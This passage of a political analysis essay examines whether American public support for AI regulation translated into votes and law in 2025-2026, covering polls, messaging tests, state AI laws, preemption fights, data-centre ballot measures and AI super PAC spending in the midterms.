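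For AI to move votes from one party to the other, voters also have to see a difference between the parties on it, and mostly they don't. In an April 2026 poll (Fox News, 2026), 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error. In November voters were still split on the question, although they trusted Democrats more on healthcare and Republicans slightly more on immigration.

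In March, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quoted Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who expected AI to be "background music" that would amplify worries about the economy, mainly through data centres and jobs. The voter survey largely supports his forecast. Questions about voters' top issue therefore miss some of AI's effect, because a person who voted over electricity prices counts as an economy voter even if she blames data centres for them. However, her vote encourages politicians to promise cheaper power, not to require safety tests.

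### Voters and non-voters

Most of the polls that advocates cite cover all adults, but politicians answer only to voters. If supporters of AI rules tended not to vote, majority support in those polls would matter less to politicians than it appears to.

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,840 registered voters. The firm used commercial voter files, rather than respondents' own reports, to check whether they had voted. Among people who voted in the 2024 general election, 59% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, compared with 50% of those who hadn't voted. The share was 71% among people who voted in the 2024 primaries, the highest of any group in the survey. Verasight concludes that polls of the general public may understate the pressure on legislators.

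Primary voters have particular power in the many districts that one party always wins, because a member there can lose her seat only in the primary. The 71% combines both parties, however, so a Republican member can't learn from it what Republican primary voters think. Among Republicans as a whole, 54% wanted significant regulation, against 65% of Democrats. Age could also explain part of the gap, since older people vote more, and in the Fox News poll of May 2026 they were more likely than the young to call AI regulation urgent.

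Verasight asked people for their opinions but not their priorities, so its survey shows who holds the majority view but not how strongly they hold it. Respondents did compare AI with other industries, and more of them wanted significant regulation of AI than of social media, casinos, sports betting or stock trading. Only pharmaceutical companies ranked higher. Primary voters trusted AI companies less than other registered voters did. When asked who should be mainly responsible for AI safety, 37% of primary voters chose the companies, compared with 46% of other registered voters, and 31% chose an independent third party, compared with 23%. Primary voters would probably support the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act.

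On jobs the groups hardly differ. In both, 78% agreed that AI would increase unemployment.

### Which risks move people

If too few supporters of AI rules base their votes on the issue, advocates can try to make them care more about it. Advocates disagree about which danger to emphasise. Soares tells people to talk about extinction, and several researchers have tested whether that works.

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments for AI rules, ran the largest American test with two partner organisations. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 people from online panels 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, judged by how likely each was to make them act, for instance by signing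 a petition or contacting their representative. They did this 15 times, seeing each message three times on average.

Of the six topics, jobs came first and children a strong second. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that scores also varied least among the messages about children, which suggests that the topic worked regardless of wording. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

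This method measures only how the messages rank against each other, so jobs would still have come first even if people had found all 18 unconvincing. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received message about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Better messages about extinction might have ranked higher, although they probably would not have overtaken jobs.

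Extinction also scored lowest in the British experiment described earlier. The most effective subject there was environmental harm, which the American test left out. The environment is also the main reason Americans give for opposing data centres, so including it might have changed the American ranking.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People avoid thinking about their own death and become defensive when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth. They also pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The 1983 film *The Day After* is a counterexample, because it showed mass death from nuclear war and still affected opinion and policy. The reply is that viewers in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities. If that is right, extinction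 warnings might work much better after a serious AI accident, and the 2025 results wouldn't apply.

Reports of real harm seemed to increase public interest in AI regulation. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

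Worry about jobs is the strongest theme, but it has limits as a voting issue. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared a lot about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Many people also expect others, rather than themselves, to lose their jobs. Although 78% of Verasight's respondents expected more unemployment, Toscano and Stone found that 47% of voters weren't worried at all that AI would take their own job in the next two years, while 27% were fairly or very worried. Among registered voters with children, 38% worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, fewer than worried about health (51%), crime (50%) or the quality of education (47%).

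This could change with the labour market, as Andy Hall expects. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center they were very concerned about people being unable to find work rose from 29% in October 2022 to 48% in October 2026.

Mobilising people over jobs or children would help AI safety advocates only indirectly. In Toscano and Stone's survey, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harming children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Congress could pass both measures without requiring anyone to test a powerful model before release. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* predicts that concern about everyday harms will create political demand for broader laws. That is possible, but neither message test measured whether people who responded to warnings about jobs went on to support safety rules for advanced AI.

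### How far the low-salience objection still holds

Data centres were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, and some winning candidates built campaigns around them. From 2023 to 2025, by contrast, sceptics could say that AI barely registered with voters, and the AI Policy Institute agreed that it was less salient than other issues.

AI's position relative to other issues may have changed less than this suggests. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research placed it 29th of 39 issues, about three quarters of the way down the list. In October, voters surveyed by Pew placed it 11th of 16, about two thirds of the way down. The lists and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a surge. Gallup repeats its question every month and had recorded no rise as of July. Blue Rose did find that AI had gained more importance in a year than any other issue, though from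 a low base.

The objection still stands for AI safety law, mainly for lack of evidence against it. None of the midterm figures separates testing, a pause or superintelligence from data centres. A future voter survey could settle much of this by asking separately about "safety rules for advanced AI" and "data centres in your area".

Low salience is a weaker objection than sceptics usually suppose, because it applies to both sides. In the senator example, the popular law cost her votes only because its opponents were five times as likely to switch as its supporters. If 2% of each group switched, she would gain 1.4 points and lose 0.4, a net gain of one point. Intense opposition to AI rules seems rare among ordinary voters. Only 8% of respondents in Toscano and Stone's survey found AI exciting, and only 9% in Verasight's wanted minimal regulation. If few people on either side base their vote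 on the issue, a legislator can safely ignore the majority, but she has no electoral reason to vote against it. Her reluctance would have to come from somewhere else, such as donors, party leaders or her own judgment.

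## Whether public support turns into law

Laws often go against majority opinion, as we would expect if legislators risk little by ignoring it. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in the American states on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, policing, health care and education, and compared it with state law. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, roughly as often as it would by chance.

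States were still more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, so a campaign that raised support from 55% to 75% would improve its chances, but majority support didn't guarantee a win. Lax and Phillips also found that law and opinion matched more often on issues that got more attention.

Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, offered a reason in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters followed the subject, and politicians depended on business for expertise, so managers usually got the rules they wanted. They had less control over the rules on executive pay, a subject that angered the public.

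AI policy includes both kinds of subject. Anyone can understand how a data centre might affect a town's electricity bills, but few people will read the clause that decides which state laws remain in force under a federal one. If Culpepper is right, public opinion should shape the law on data centres, while companies shape the detailed rules for powerful models. His cases also count against Anton Leicht's advice to keep AI safety law out of public attention, because they suggest that laws made that way will follow whatever the industry's experts recommend.

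### Background checks for gun buyers

Background checks on all gun buyers have long been among the most popular policies in America, but Congress still hasn't required them. Federal law makes licensed dealers check whether a buyer has a disqualifying record, but it exempts many private sellers. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate voted on an amendment to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales. In polls, about nine in ten Americans supported universal checks. The amendment got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. A 2022 law tightened the checks on buyers under 21 but did not extend them to all private sales.

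Politicians may have voted no because they underestimated support, as the surveys of candidates and congressional aides suggest, or because opponents of gun control were more likely to base their votes on the issue. Ballot measures show how large the majority is when voters decide for themselves. Broockman and Skovron estimated that more than 70% of people in every district supported background checks. But only 59% of voters in Washington state approved them in 2014. In 2016, Nevada's measure passed with barely more than 50%, and Maine's failed with 48%.

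Supporters outspent opponents in both Nevada and Maine, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the results. Opponents said the measures would criminalize lending a gun to a friend, and poll questions about background checks don't include that objection. People who are unsure about a measure's details may also vote no to keep things as they are. Nevada's measure passed but had no effect at first, because it relied on the FBI to run the checks and the FBI declined. The state's attorney general declared the law unenforceable, and the legislature repaired it in 2019.

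Support for Maine's gun measure fell by at least 22 points between the estimate and the vote. The same fall would take support for compulsory AI testing from 79% in the University of Maryland's survey to 57%, still a majority, and support for an AI pause from 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey to 42%. The real fall in Maine was probably larger, since support averaged 84% across the country's districts, and a 30-point fall would leave testing at 49%. The comparison may overstate how much support AI measures would lose, though. Tens of millions of Americans own guns and may expect a gun law to restrict them personally, but most voters wouldn't expect that of rules for a handful of AI developers.

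### The fight over preemption

The fight over a moratorium on state AI laws was closer than the Senate's final vote in July 2025, when senators rejected it 99 to 1 in an apparent win for public opinion over the industry. The House had already passed the budget bill with a moratorium in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz led the effort to keep it and negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium.

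The vote matched public opinion. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, report an April 2025 survey in which 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, wanted strict government regulation of AI. They don't claim that this caused the vote, and senators were under more direct pressure from 17 Republican governors and from attorneys general and legislators of both parties. These officials were defending their own powers, and the provision would also have denied states that regulated AI a share of $500 million in federal funds. Governors answer to voters, so public opinion may have influenced senators through them, but nobody has shown that it did.

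Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were trying to revive preemption by November. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025) describes a poll of 2,257 likely voters commissioned by Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes preemption. In the poll, a Democrat in Congress who backed preemption would lose some support from 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents, by their own account. Such answers exaggerate the votes at stake, and the sponsor wanted this result. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, still avoided taking a position that week, saying that the issue hadn't reached the leadership.

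After Congress again failed to pass preemption, President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up the Justice Department task force and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Because an executive order needs no votes in Congress, the coalition that had won in July could not vote it down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement on 1 July 2026 that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has that power.

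States can also lose rules after passing them, as Colorado did. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had doubts about the original when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up his decision. The University of Maryland's survey of one competitive district in the state suggests that Coloradans haven't turned against strict rules.

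In Congress, the argument moved to the wording of the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the version that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June. The bill they introduced in July would stop states from adding new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reports. On 19 November, 16 days after the midterms, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one.

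Polls had shown little support for preemption well before Trahan changed the clause. The difference by 19 November was that control of the House had changed. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may advance the bill without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the revisions. Public opinion probably helped mainly by changing who holds the seats, and most voters had other reasons for their votes.

### What states have passed

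States have done far more than Congress, although most of their bills fail too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law.

California is the best test of whether public support decides the outcome, because it considered two bills covering the same companies within about a year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, when polls already showed strong support for it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Public opinion had changed little, but the new bill was much milder and Anthropic supported it. This is some evidence for the view of Soares's friend that a gentler SB 1047 might have passed, although SB 53 was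 far weaker than what the friend had in mind.

The same thing happened in New York. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the developers of the most powerful models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. In both states, polls found that majorities wanted companies to prove their models safe, but the laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Public support may have helped put these laws on the agenda, but negotiations between governors, legislators and companies determined how strong they would be.

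Industry opposition doesn't always stop AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reports. In Utah, however, Fiefia withdrew a bill much like California's and plans to reintroduce it.

Some early state AI laws owed little to public opinion. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) traces how four of them passed between 2019 and 2022. In 2019, Illinois became the first state to regulate AI in hiring, by making companies notify applicants and get their consent before software analysed their video interviews. The bill left its first committee without debate or witnesses. The same year, Idaho gave the public the right to inspect the algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. One of the bill's strongest backers was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies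 that lose business when courts release people without bail. Hardly anyone was asking for either law, though the public may have approved of both.

### Washington in 2026

By September 2026, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that legislation might not come quickly. The White House accord, a voluntary scheme, came later that month. A voluntary scheme was the less popular choice in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, but the accord let the president show that he was acting five weeks before an election. It also followed a series of AI-enabled hacks, so it is unclear from the timing alone whether voters or the hacks prompted it. If voters did, their concern won a promise from the companies but no law.

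The main obstacles remain after the midterms. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance, and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat backed a safety bill, it would still need four Republican senators to advance. Overriding a veto from Trump would take two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Majority support in the polls doesn't help much unless it includes a majority of Republicans.

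Congress has moved faster on data centres. According to Crowell & Moring, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would direct the federal energy regulator to protect electricity customers from data centre costs. The bill also changes the permit process for building projects, which may be why some senators voted for it. Still, the vote came six days after an election in which data centres were prominent.

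Citizens can also write to the government directly, but almost none do. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied official consultations on AI in three countries and concluded that less than 1% of the population took part. The share was far smaller than that. The United States received 326 comments, or about one for every million people, while Australia received 510 and Colombia 73.

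George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) attributes limited public participation in AI consultations to weak publicity and technical questions. Colombia released its draft plan two days before its consultation began, and the American consultation had 52 sub-questions. The university also says that academics, firms and policy insiders sent most of the submissions, but that doesn't fit the American case, where individuals sent 74%.

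Aaronson and Moreno found no clear sign that the American or Colombian comments changed policy, and only limited adjustments in Australia. The American consultation was about AI models that developers publish for anyone to download, so few people who want safety testing would have noticed it. A poll would be a better guide to the majority's view, since the people who answer a call for comments choose themselves. The finding shows that calls for comments give officials almost no information about public opinion, but not that officials would ignore a majority view they could see.

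### Limits on data centres

Voters often made data centre law themselves, through ballot measures. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other counts for that day go up to 45. For the whole year, Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a count by the elections site Ballotpedia of 47 measures decided, 46 of them in favour of tighter limits. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the November measures, and that 77% of voters sided against the data centres.

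Some headlines overstated what those votes did. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports only that at least six places voted for an outright ban. Many other measures apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electricity demand, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Bans were popular where voters had the choice, winning 76% of the vote in Urbana, Ohio, and 77% in Hubbard, Ohio, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects, one of the mildest proposals on any ballot.

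Unlike the gun measures, the data-centre limits did about as well as the polls or better. Opposition to a local data centre was 65% in Quinnipiac's poll and 75% in an August poll by the news site Heatmap. Towns that hold such a vote usually have a project nearby that worries residents, which raises support for a limit. Voters who were unsure could also keep things as they were by approving a data-centre limit, whereas with a gun law they had to reject the measure. Campaigners for an AI pause could likewise present it as the cautious choice, though their opponents would present it as a new government restriction.

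The campaign group Data Center Resistance says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The figure comes from one side, but even a much smaller advantage would show that outspending opponents wasn't enough to overcome public opinion in this case.

Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters' concerns were mainly local. Their votes had an effect, but state law often protects projects already approved. Limits on new sites may even make existing data centres more valuable by reducing competition. A company that can't build in one town can look for another, so local votes would slow AI development only if enough places restricted data centres.

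The results suggest that a popular policy has a better chance when people can vote on it directly and understand what it would change for them. Voters in Colorado and Washington legalised marijuana, one of the Center for AI Policy's examples, this way in 2012. About half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot, so advocates could try to pass AI safety testing there. But the benefits of testing would be much harder to see than the effects of a nearby data centre, and federal law could preempt the result.

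### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which is unrelated to the research firm of the same name, wants stricter rules. Its backers include Anthropic and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives both networks' totals from when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

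| Network | Reported spending | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 (59%) |

Other counts are lower. A tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put all AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races at $79 million across 68 seats. Most of this was spent before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

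The success rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Public First took more risks, and several of the Republicans it supported lost in a bad year for their party. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar ones who received none.

The networks' biggest fight was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores lost. The industry's spending may have helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also advocates AI rules and campaigned on AI safety.

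The victory also caused trouble for Leading the Future. After pressure from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million, and the network's one named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers he interviewed thought the committees had realised that the public disliked them. Leading the Future gave a different reason, which could also be true. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy.

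When the industry did enter a contested race late, it lost. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Opposition to AI may have contributed to her defeat, but The Straits Times' *US midterms* also offers more ordinary explanations. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Republicans also lost in races without AI money.

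Supporters of AI rules can take more encouragement from what the candidates did. Manny Rutinel, who had championed Colorado's state AI laws, made that record central to his campaign and won a competitive House seat. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a seat. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Donalds evidently didn't think backing AI rules would hurt him. These examples suggest that binding standards are now well inside the Overton window, which they weren't in 2023.

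Political spending can still block a law without winning an election. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so opponents need to stop it only once or weaken it along the way. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network still had just over $20 million.

### Whether the majority would survive a party fight

Neither network has run a national campaign to persuade the public that AI rules are a bad idea, so nobody knows how well majority support would hold up against one. Support also crosses party lines in most polls, but that could change if the parties took opposite sides.

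In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators' offices. Among the legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, while 53% of Republicans preferred looser oversight. Fewer than 2% of the offices contacted replied, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

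In the case studies, party lines appeared when a bill touched an existing dispute, such as racial justice, or used a stronger tool. Idaho's bill on pretrial algorithms drew opposition when it required proof that the tools were free of bias. It passed unanimously after the sponsors dropped that requirement and asked only for transparency. In Illinois, a 2019 notice rule had support from both parties, but in 2021 a bloc of Republicans voted against a proposal to make some companies using AI in hiring report applicants' race.

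How partisan a vote was also depended on which groups took part. In 2021, insurance companies and civil rights groups took opposite sides over a Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a stricter Colorado bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Academics were the largest group of witnesses, and the technology's developers had little support from the police and schools that used it. Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that became law, so they can't say how often party conflict stopped a bill from passing.

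They suspect that early agreement on mild rules was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it headed off something stronger, and Democrats could accept it as a first step. The FRONTIER Act may face the same problem. Both parties agreed on measures like its incident reports and published safety plans, but they split on strong tools like an official's power to suspend a company's work.

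There are already signs of a partisan split. Miller and colleagues describe Democrats who made opposition to the technology industry part of winning campaigns, and the main bills to ban superintelligence come from the left. But one of the three leaders of the new House caucus on AI safety is a Republican, Senator Hawley is working with a Democrat on liability for AI hacking, and Republican officials such as Fiefia are defending state laws.

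A partisan fight could prevent a federal law even if most of the public still supported one. In the University of Maryland's survey, 84% of Republicans supported a compulsory test. If that fell to 50%, and Republicans were two fifths of the public, overall support would fall from 79% to about 65%. That is still a large majority, but Republican senators would no longer have most of their own voters behind them, and the bill would need at least four of their votes.

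States that one party controls could pass AI laws regardless, as Colorado did with its insurance law. Democrats have just taken full control of six more states. If those states pass strong AI laws over Republican opposition, technology companies will have more reason to seek federal preemption, and Republicans in Congress will have more reason to grant it.
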